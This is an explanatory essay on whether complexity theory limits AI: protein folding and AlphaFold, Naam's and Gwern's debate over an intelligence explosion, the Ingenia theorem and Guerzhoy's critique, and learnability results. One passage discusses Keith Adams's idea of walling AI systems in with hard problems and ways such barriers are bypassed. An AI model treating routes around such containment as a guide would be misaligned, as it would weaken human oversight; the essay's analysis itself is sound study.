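A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. The 1990s proofs that protein folding is NP-hard were about simplified models, so they did not establish that computers would never predict real proteins' shapes well, although they seemed to suggest it.

The HP model, a simplified model of protein folding, has only two kinds of amino acid: H, which avoids water, and P, which doesn't. The chain lies on the points of a grid and cannot cross itself. The aim is to find the fold with the lowest energy, which is the one with the most contacts. A contact is a pair of Hs that are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain. The chain HPPH has one contact if it bends into a U and none if it stays straight. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether a chain has a fold with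 at least a given number of contacts is NP-complete on a three-dimensional grid, and another group proved the same for two dimensions.

Berger and Leighton's proof uses protein chains that encode a packing puzzle, so that finding the best fold solves the puzzle. Living things have no reason to make such chains. A typical random sequence has many possible shapes with similar energies, and a protein that settled into a different shape each time would be useless to a cell. Evolution has favoured sequences that fold reliably, in which most of the local attractions pull towards the same final shape, so natural proteins are a very unusual sample of possible chains.

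In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not try all its possible shapes. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. As with the 22 cities, the large number rules out only a search that tries every possibility.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's structure with a neural network instead of searching for the fold with the lowest energy. The network was trained on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment. Its input includes the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact in the folded shape. The network uses such patterns to predict the position of each atom,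 and gives a score for how reliable the prediction is.

In a blind test in 2020, the typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have regions with no fixed shape to predict.

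AlphaFold's task therefore meets none of the three conditions in the hardness result. AlphaFold works on evolved proteins rather than all chains, uses extra information about related proteins, and gives a good estimate without a guarantee. Its success is not evidence that P = NP, which would require an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time.

Proteins don't solve the general problem of finding a chain's lowest-energy shape either. Some don't even reach their own. The serpins, a family of proteins that block certain enzymes, work in a shape that isn't their most stable, and they snap into a more stable one when an enzyme cuts them. Other proteins misfold and clump together, as in Alzheimer's disease. If someone built a real chain that encoded a hard packing puzzle, it would probably get stuck in one of its many wrong shapes without solving the puzzle.

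## Does complexity theory cap what greater intelligence or speed can gain?

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam also used protein folding as an example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which argued in early 2014 that an AI could not rapidly improve itself into something godlike. In such an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and each round takes less time than the last. Naam called this scenario "almost certainly wrong" because the work that most real problems require grows much faster than their size.

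His main evidence came from chemistry. Exact simulation is infeasible for molecules with more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take about n² steps. He then supposed that designing intelligence is also an n² problem. In that case, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and later gains would keep shrinking, so intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI.

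In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern builds a general argument out of Naam's posts and a similar passage by Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer. The argument is that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse and no one can solve large instances of them, so the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals. This would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run, so even very intelligent AIs would not change the world much. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes every premise.

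The argument is strongest without the claim about NP-hardness, which fails for many tasks because typical instances are easy or a good approximation is enough. It needs only the assumption that, in practice, each further step of difficulty takes twice the resources of the one before. Extra intelligence would then gain too little to justify the resources, even without any proof about P and NP.

### Where Naam's ceiling comes from

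A simple model reproduces Naam's numbers. In it, the human team has level 1, and designing a mind of level x takes x²/4 years of the team's work. In one year the team builds an AI of level 2. That AI works twice as fast, so it does two team-years of work in a year, enough to design an AI of level 2.83, which is 41% higher. The next AI reaches 3.36, a gain of 19%. Progress stops at level 4, because an AI of level 4 does four team-years of work in a year, exactly the amount needed to design another mind of level 4.

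The model has a ceiling because each AI starts its design from scratch and has only one year to finish it. As Gwern points out, an AI could "design" an equally intelligent one with almost no work by copying itself. The table compares Naam's version with one in which each AI continues from the existing design, so the work accumulates. The work required is x²/4 in both versions.

| Year | Level if each AI starts from scratch | Level if each AI builds on earlier work |
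|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 17.8 |

The values in the last column grow without limit, but each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the one before. So if difficulty grows as n², Naam is right that there is no explosion but wrong that progress stops at a doubling. If each level required twice as much work as the level below it, growth would be far slower, but it would still not stop.

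If the work needed for each doubling grew in proportion to the level already reached, doublings would come at regular intervals. If it grew more slowly, they would come faster and faster. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a threshold of this kind for AI software running on a fixed amount of hardware. Each doubling takes less time than the last when the rate of return on research is above the threshold, at least until the returns fall, and more time when it is below. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also covers cases where self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress, and warns that this could still be dangerous if AI capabilities sped up more than safety research.

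Complexity theory can't determine which side of the threshold we are on. "A mind of level 2" is not a problem instance with an input length, so no theorem determines whether the difficulty of building a mind of level x grows as x² or x^0.9. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires multiplying several poorly known probabilities.

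Naam offers one real case. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better chips, which then helped design the next generation. Computing power kept doubling at a roughly constant rate, so growth neither exploded nor hit a ceiling, but Intel was also increasing its research spending at the same time.

### What a millionfold speedup buys

How much an agent gains from more computing depends on how the cost of its task grows.

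| Steps needed | Gain from a million times more computing |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 20 more variables, since 2²⁰ is about a million |
| 1.307ⁿ | 52 more variables |
| n³ | Inputs 100 times larger |
| n² | Inputs 1,000 times larger |
| n | Inputs a million times larger |
| The same task as before | 2.6 seconds instead of 30 days |

The first row shows the strongest case for diminishing returns, since an agent that could search 100 variables can now search only 120. The second row uses the best running time known for 3-SAT before October 2026. The newer algorithms are faster only on formulas too large to write down, and if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, there may be little further improvement to find.

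Greater intelligence, unlike greater speed, can move a task to a different row by finding a better algorithm. With 10¹² steps, a program that tries every assignment can handle 40 variables, while one that takes 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables can handle 103. The first program would need a computer about nine billion billion times faster to handle 103.

Most rivalries are not contests to solve the largest instance. If an attacker and a defender are both looking for the same flaw in the same program, the last row applies, and the side that finishes in 2.6 seconds has a month to use the result before the other side finds it. The first row applies when one side can choose the size of the other's task. For example, adding 20 bits to a cryptographic key cancels out a millionfold speedup in trying every key.

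Games are an intermediate case. Suppose that looking one move further ahead in chess takes ten times as much computation. A million times more computation then lets a player look only six moves further ahead, but a player who sees six moves further than the opponent will usually win.

### Testing Gwern's replies

P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers, so computational hardness does not protect humans in particular. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because better rules of thumb than ours would be enough. But machines would not necessarily get far ahead, as Gwern conceded when a Reddit commenter made the same point. If nobody can do the hard tasks, Naam can still argue that everyone is about equally powerful.

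Complexity classes also leave out constant factors. Good code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and a capable agent can acquire more machines. Gwern suggests that such gains could let an AI handle inputs two or even ten times larger. This is right for polynomial tasks. On an n² task, for example, a thousandfold gain allows inputs about 32 times larger. But on a 2ⁿ search the same gain adds only ten variables, and going from 100 variables to 200 would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as much computing.

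An agent can often avoid exponential computation by accepting an approximate answer or by changing the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner paints white lines on the floor or puts up barcodes. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Changing the problem works well when the agent controls its surroundings, but less well against an opponent who benefits from the difficulty and can restore it.

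Gwern's most persuasive reply is that a small advantage can decide a competition. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at about 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would be expected to score 94% of the points against him. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Much smaller advantages also add up. A player who wins 55% of rounds wins about 84% of contests of 101 rounds and 99.9% of contests of 1,001 rounds, if the rounds are independent. But an advantage that grows over time can still be modest. Gwern also mentions investors who do 1% better each year, and someone who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has only about a third more money after 30 years. The reply is strong when there are many rounds and the winner takes most of the prize, and weaker when the loser keeps nearly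 everything.

Brains show that diminishing returns can go together with enormous consequences. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. It is hard to argue that we are 113 times as intelligent, but we have remade the planet and cats have not. (Since nobody has a unit for intelligence, this is an illustration more than a measurement.)

An AI can also have large effects without solving any problem that humans can't. Naam expected the first smarter-than-human AI to be no match for the tens of thousands of people whose work went into building it. But a company can copy a program onto as much hardware as it can afford, while a champion Go player has to be picked from millions of children and trained for more than 15 years. No complexity result limits the number of copies. This reply and the ones about speed on fixed tasks and small advantages in competition are the strongest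 against the diminishing-returns argument, because all three still apply when every problem involved is exponentially hard.

### Go, chaos and walls made of hard problems

The Reddit commenter lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, thought Gwern had gone too far. Many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and some arise naturally. One example was working out who wins, and by how much, from a random position in Go. Even a galaxy-sized quantum computer might not finish this before the end of the universe.

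Theorists have proved that deciding the winner on an n × n Go board is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. As with Sudoku, the theorem does not apply to a board of one fixed size. The usual 19 × 19 board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no computer could list them all, though there might be a way to solve the game without doing so. lazygraduatestudent adds that an AI doesn't need to solve Go to easily beat every human player.

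The other example was chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow quickly. A simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and deletes the first digit after the point at each step. To predict the first digit after 50 steps, we need the 51st digit of the starting number. The calculation is trivial, so the only difficulty is measuring the starting number precisely enough. If we measure it a million times more precisely, we get 20 more digits and can predict 20 more steps, just as a millionfold speedup adds 20 variables to a 2ⁿ search.

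So chaos does limit what an AI can predict, but usually for lack of data, not because the problem is in a hard class. (Some physical systems are hard to predict even from exact data. A computer running a long program is one.)

Gwern's answer, which goes back to a lecture by John von Neumann, is that we can control the processes we can't predict. For example, nobody can predict where a broomstick balanced on one hand would fall in a minute's time, but a person can keep it upright by correcting the hand's position many times a second. This requires only short forecasts, along with frequent measurements and enough force to make the corrections. Nobody has enough force to steer a hurricane. In politics, it seems reasonable to conclude, as lazygraduatestudent does, that an AI might never be able to predict accurately how the world will respond to its manoeuvres. Humans would have a similar problem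 predicting the AI's manoeuvres.

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, makes the more ambitious proposal of building barriers around AI systems out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers. He expects to find more such barriers in nature because, he argues, intractability results hold no matter how smart the systems are.

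That is true of a theorem, but Adams's examples are poor walls, because programs regularly find the shortest tour, satisfy a formula and pack the most valuable items into a bag, even in large instances. A problem is a wall only if its typical instances are hard and there is no way around it. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency gets past encryption without solving the underlying mathematical problem, such as intercepting computers in the post or tapping undersea cables. Some of the limits have also changed since Adams wrote in 2025, when the 3SUM hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis still stood.

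On the narrower point that no AI could be omnipotent, all three writers agree.

### How fast can anyone multiply matrices?

A problem may take fewer steps to solve than the best known method uses, and some arguments about the limits of AI overlook this. Matrix multiplication is an example. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications, and for a long time people assumed that this was the minimum. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications, after reportedly setting out to prove that eight were needed (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

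Strassen's method also works when the four entries of each table are themselves tables. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

By early 2026 the record was about 2.371, and progress had almost stopped. Most of the recent improvements came from one technique, the laser method. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, cites a 2015 proof that the standard form of this technique cannot get below 2.3725, and that broad generalisations of it cannot get below about 2.3078. These bounds apply only to the technique, so they don't rule out a superintelligence reaching 2.3 by another method.

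In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. The proof started from polynomial multiplication, so the limits on the laser method did not apply. It did not spell out an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives one.

Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 polynomials P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pass's algorithm multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, which takes c multiplications. It then shifts the results into line and adds them. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ at one end and the last product at the other. From AP₁ the algorithm can work out AP₂, then AP₃, and so on, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. The algorithm uses the empty space between the two ends to carry part of one more product.

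That makes c + 2 results from c multiplications. The polynomials have to be slightly longer, which uses up some of the gain. After many repetitions, the method can achieve any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which beats the old record. For c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are so large that nobody would ever run it.

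*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) reports that other researchers soon proved that one set of rules for combining such steps could not improve on 9/4. This was again a limit on a method, as was the estimate of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables for 3-SAT. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, that estimate covers Anthropic's kind of algorithm but not OpenAI's.

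On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no exact method of multiplying matrices using only the four arithmetic operations can have an exponent below 9/4, as Kasanmascheff describes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The proof connects matrix multiplication to element distinctness, the problem of checking a list for repeats. A lower exponent would allow many list-checking circuits to be compressed into one, and repeated compression would make them smaller than a proved minimum. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof of the exponent. The result contradicts a September preprint by Zhi-Wei Sun that puts the exponent at 2.

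The minimum for checking lists was itself a new result. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not announced it and that outside researchers noticed it in the paper. The result shows that circuits of logic gates for element distinctness, the problem of checking whether a list contains repeats, must grow faster than the list. Earlier bounds of this kind, such as the 3.1n gates proved in 2022, grew only in proportion to the input. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thought the new bound might matter more than the result about matrices. He said that if the chance of someone settling P versus NP had been 1% the day before, it was now perhaps 5%.

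So an AI found a real cap on what greater intelligence can gain in matrix multiplication. The paper also gives a minimum for every size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, though Lean has not checked that part. For two 1,000 × 1,000 tables the minimum is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the school method, so no future discovery can reduce the school method's count by more than a factor of about 360. But an AI company could still buy faster chips, accept approximate products or design models that need fewer multiplications.

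A second paper from the same day did the same for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n samples. Root.cz (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced this to about n√(log n) and proved that circuits which only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights need at least a constant times n√(log n) gates. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20. If we ignore constant factors, the new method is at most about 4.5 (√20) times faster, and no circuit of this kind can do much better.

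### Physics and slow experiments

Physics limits how many steps a computer can take on any problem. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of memory releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A computer that used the Sun's whole output for a year could therefore erase at most about 2¹⁸¹ bits. If it erased one bit for every assignment it tried, it could search all the assignments of 181 variables. An ordinary processor that tries a billion assignments a second can search all the assignments of about 55 variables in a year.

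(A colder computer could do better, and so could one designed to erase very little.)

This limit applies only to the number of steps a computer can take, so whether a particular formula is out of reach also depends on how many steps are needed to solve it. The Sun-powered computer could not solve a 3-SAT formula with 200 variables by trying every assignment. With the 1.307ⁿ algorithm, it would need only about 10²³ steps, which it could finish in far less than a second.

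Experiments can also hold an AI back, and complexity theory does not cover them. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly a computer analyses the results. If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of laboratory work, and the two cannot overlap, an AI that thinks a million times faster finishes it in just over six months instead of twelve. To go faster still, it would have to learn the same things from fewer or shorter experiments.

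## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

The arguments about diminishing returns assume that someone can build a human-level AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) believe they have proved that, in practice, nobody can do this by training a system on examples of human behaviour. They published this result, the Ingenia theorem, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that creating human-level minds is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a decoy.

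The proof supports the conclusion that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. But it does not show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that such methods fail to learn.

### The problem Dr Ingenia has to solve

The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect examples from a probability distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, which is a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s.

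Van Rooij and colleagues make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist.

The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, gives Ingenia access to examples from D and a whole number K. The task is to find a program A, at most K bits long, that does better than chance on new situations:

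Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The method may also fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large, so 1/n² is enough but 1/2ⁿ is not.

Suppose there are 10 possible behaviours and 3 of them are human-like in any given situation. Random choice then succeeds 30% of the time. If n is 100 and both ε(n) and δ(n) are 1/n, the program has to succeed 31% of the time, and the method has to find such a program in one attempt in 100. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low on purpose, reasoning that if even this is infeasible, so is faithfully imitating a person.

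### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to AI-by-Learning. The input is a source of examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, together with a number k. One of two things is true:

- In the perfect case, some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- In the chance case, no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the advantage over a coin flip is at most about 10⁻³⁰.

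The problem is to decide which case holds. Some instances are easy, such as one where y is always the third bit of x. But *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that the general problem is NP-hard under reductions that may use coin flips. The question had been open for decades, partly because Ker-I Ko had shown around 1990 that no relativizing proof could settle it.

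Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times, each time on new examples.
3. Test every program it produces on further examples, and keep the best one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly does better than a coin flip, and "chance" if it does not.

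For example, suppose the method succeeds in one run out of 10, and a successful run gives a program that is right 55% of the time. In 50 runs, the probability that every run fails is about 0.5%. We test each program on 10,000 examples. In the perfect case, at least one program will almost certainly get about 5,500 right. In the chance case, they will all get 5,000, give or take 50 or so. A threshold of 5,250 separates the two cases reliably.

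A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. This result, which Van Rooij and colleagues call a contradiction, contradicts only the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. Most theorists believe that assumption, but it is unproved, as is P ≠ NP.

The limit on the program's length is also essential. In the chance case, a program longer than k bits might predict y well, and if Ingenia's method could return it, step 4 would give the wrong answer. Hirahara's theorem allows somewhat longer programs, but it does not cover learners that can return a program of any length. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that an engineer who buys more memory faces the same problem with a larger K. But the hard instances for the larger K are different distributions, so the theorem does not rule out that extra memory would help with the original distribution.

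### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They first reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Calling it inevitable, they argue, requires a feasible procedure that is certain to produce it, and the theorem rules that out. They also reject the idea of learning human abilities one at a time and then combining them, because if both steps were feasible, the whole task would be too, which contradicts the theorem.

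They expect existing AI systems to look human-like in casual use and to fail under rigorous testing. They write that such systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", however good the systems become. But even a very accurate program can be wrong in that many situations. About 10³⁰ situations can be described in 100 bits, so a program that is right in 99.9% of them is still wrong in about 10²⁷.

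They also criticise what they call makeism in cognitive science, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. They would prefer researchers to use the theory of computation to test explanations of how minds work. For example, a psychologist might propose that people choose by finding the best of all possible plans. If no feasible algorithm could do that, people can't be doing it either, and the theory needs revision.

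This second conclusion does not depend on the Ingenia theorem. An article from Radboud University about later work by van Rooij and Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. A perfect imitation of human behaviour could likewise leave that behaviour unexplained.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different distributions. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. Ingenia's method could work well on human behaviour but fail on that other distribution, and then step 2 of the reduction would also fail.

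The reduction does work if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution that a fast program can generate. But then the theorem shows only that some efficiently computable functions are infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have believed since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. A formula with only two terms per clause, for example, is easy to solve.

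Guerzhoy tests the proof on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "behaviour" with "label", every step stays the same, and we would have to conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. In case someone replies that ImageNet is intractable and the network was lucky, Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly easy. The proof would also apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

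Human behaviour supplies a similar example. Suppose the situation is a piece of English text that stops partway through a sentence, and the behaviour is the next letter the writer typed. A random guess is right about 4% of the time, while a program that always answers "e" is right about 12% of the time, however long the text is. The program is useless, and typing letters is a tiny part of human behaviour. But the program meets the theorem's standard, so the theorem cannot be true of every distribution that comes from people.

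The closest thing to a reply from the original side is an earlier social media post by van Rooij, which Guerzhoy discusses. Van Rooij's point was that the distributions in the theorem are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate them. This restriction excludes patterns that are close to pure noise, but it still allows many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, including the outputs of ciphers. Guerzhoy points out that it also allows sentences no person would ever produce.

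### Could human data contain the hard cases?

Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a person with pen and paper can carry out any computation. If so, people can encrypt messages by hand, and records of human behaviour could include the outputs of a good cipher, which nobody can feasibly learn to predict from examples alone.

The extreme example is the one-time pad, in which a person combines a message with a secret string of random bits and never reuses the string. If the training data leave out the string, no learner can predict the result. But another person couldn't predict it either, so failing at this doesn't make a machine less human-like. If the situation includes the string, the learner only has to combine it with the message, which is easy.

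The same choice comes up with less extreme examples. If the data include the intermediate steps a person wrote down, the task may be much easier to learn. Including a computer program for the cipher may make it easier still, since the learner could use the program instead of working out the rule from its results. If someone removes all of this, the data are hard to learn from because the useful parts are missing. Guerzhoy does not claim that a repair is impossible, but he thinks it would have to show that the unlearnable part of the data matters in its own right.

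### What learning theory does prove

Some learning problems have been proved hard, even for very small networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with three artificial neurons. Two each compute a weighted sum of the inputs and switch on if it exceeds a threshold, and the third combines their answers. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds makes the network give the right answer on every example in a training set. Others have since proved similar results for the kinds of neuron used in modern networks.

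These results concern the worst case, and engineers do not usually need weights that fit every example perfectly. They can also change the network, as Blum and Rivest pointed out. Training is also NP-hard for a network whose third neuron switches on when exactly one of the other two does. Call the other two neurons' weighted sums L₁ and L₂, with the thresholds already subtracted. Exactly one of these neurons is on when L₁ and L₂ have opposite signs, so that L₁ × L₂ is negative.

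Multiplying out that product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of all the products of two inputs. A single neuron that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore do the same job, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs that are each 0 or 1, the larger model has 5,051 weights instead of about 200 but is much easier to train. As in Perfect-vs-Chance, the difficulty came partly from requiring a small model.

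Cryptography gives a stronger result, in which the size of the learned program is limited only by the time needed to write it. A pseudorandom function is fast to compute with a secret key, but nobody without the key can tell its outputs from coin flips. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* why such functions are hard to learn. Suppose a learner could see examples of one and then predict its output on a new input noticeably more than half the time. On a truly random function, the learner would be right only half the time. We could then tell pseudorandom functions from random ones by running the learner on an unknown function and checking its prediction, which should be impossible without the key.

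If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, and no fast learner can then do even slightly better than guessing on every function that small circuits compute. This holds in typical cases as well as the worst case, because a randomly chosen key is enough to defeat the learner. A function can therefore be easy to compute but infeasible to learn. For example, the code for a standard cipher is only a few kilobytes, but a million examples of its output do not help anyone without the key predict the next one.

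Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between this result and the success of machine learning. The result concerns methods guaranteed to learn every small circuit, and nobody has shown that the methods used in practice have that guarantee or that they break ciphers. More restricted learning tasks are more likely to have fast algorithms.

Another result is about how training data are generated. Suppose a company wants to teach a network to recognise satisfiable formulas and writes a fast program to generate formulas with correct yes-or-no labels. The random bits that the program used to make a formula are a certificate for its label, whether yes or no, because anyone can rerun the program with those bits and check. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) concludes that, if NP ≠ coNP, such data can cover only an easier task, one that belongs to both classes. A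 high score on similar test data would therefore not show that the network had learned the original task.

### No free lunch

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, to argue that general intelligence is impossible. These theorems state that, averaged over every possible function, all learners are equally accurate on unseen inputs.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the yes-or-no answers for five of the eight possible three-bit inputs and has to predict the other three. There are eight ways to fill in the missing answers, and all of them fit the examples. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets an average of 1.5 out of 3 right over those eight possibilities. A learner that looks for patterns therefore does no better on average than one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern.

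The theorems need no assumption about P and NP, and they apply to human learners too. But the average gives equal weight to every function, and almost all functions have no pattern. There are 2^(2⁴⁰) yes-or-no functions of 40 bits, and 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Programs of at most a billion bits can compute fewer than 2^1,000,000,001 of them, a vanishingly small share. If most functions that matter in our world are in that share, a learner that prefers simple patterns will usually do better than one that does not.

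A learner's built-in preference for some patterns is called its inductive bias. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so once it can recognise an ear on the left of a photograph, it can recognise one on the right. That bias suits photographs, but it would be of little use if someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way.

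Guerzhoy argues that any proof about human-level AI has to address inductive bias, because a good inductive bias might make human behaviour feasible to learn even if blind search could not feasibly learn it. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, stated the theorem with a condition: learning human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In practice, every learner makes such assumptions.

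Children learn to behave like people in under 20 years, which is evidence that a suitable bias exists. They also learn by asking questions and trying things out, not only from examples. Their success does not show that engineers will find an equally good bias, but nobody has proved that engineers won't.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they propose.

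| Kind of limit | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No program can produce human-level language | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
| Complexity | Some program can, but it may take too long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem, which is about working out what an action changes |
| Learnability | A fast program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
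| Representation | Language models cannot contain such a program | Comparisons with simple models that look only at the last few words |
| Category error | Producing language is not computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning |

Many arguments are about learnability even when they seem to be about something else. For example, Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that language models lack a model of how the world works. A large enough network could contain one, so the question is whether training on text would produce it.

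Guerzhoy also argues against combining P ≠ NP with the claim that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language. The argument is that a physical process on Earth produced humans, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This has some force against the claim that human-level minds are infeasible to produce by any means, but much less against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not work by copying examples of human behaviour. Evolution also produced humans only once, so it is hard to say how the difficulty of evolving them grows with n.

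### What a sound proof would have to specify

A sound proof would have to cover a family of possible distributions, not just the actual one. If human behaviour is a single distribution and a suitable program exists, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a method that just prints that program is very fast, so no theorem can show that every method is slow. The same is true of any single instance of a problem. The family might contain all the ways human minds could work, given what psychologists and biologists already know. The proof would then have to show that typical members of this family are hard to learn, not just a few strange ones.

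A proof that learning is hard in typical cases would need a different assumption from P ≠ NP, because nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that any NP problem is hard on typical instances. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima tie this question closely to learning. They prove that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard, on average, to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits a set of examples about as well as possible. A proof about human-level AI could start from the assumption that NP is hard on average, or from the existence of one-way functions, but it would still have to connect the assumption to human behaviour.

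A proof would also need a definition of "human-like". Predicting exactly what one person will do is much harder than behaving in a way that other people would accept as human. The standard must be high enough to exclude a program that always answers "e" but low enough for a human to pass.

The proof would also have to state what information the learner receives. Real systems can learn from explanations, computer code and the results of their own actions, and some can ask questions. A theorem about a learner that sees only situations and responses would not apply to them. Nor would a theorem that limits the length of the learned program, unless the proof shows why engineers could not use a longer one.

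Finally, a proof that human-level AI is out of reach for the next few decades would have to give a minimum number of steps or examples needed to learn at the size of situation people deal with, and show that this is more than anyone could run or collect in that time. Showing that the number grows exponentially with n would not be enough, because it might still be manageable at that size.

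## Do limits on one pass through a neural network limit an AI agent?

The Ingenia theorem is about whether training can produce a capable model. A different argument is that the trained model does too little computation to solve hard problems. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a network called a transformer. The amount of arithmetic in one run, called a forward pass, depends on the length of the text but not on how hard the question is.

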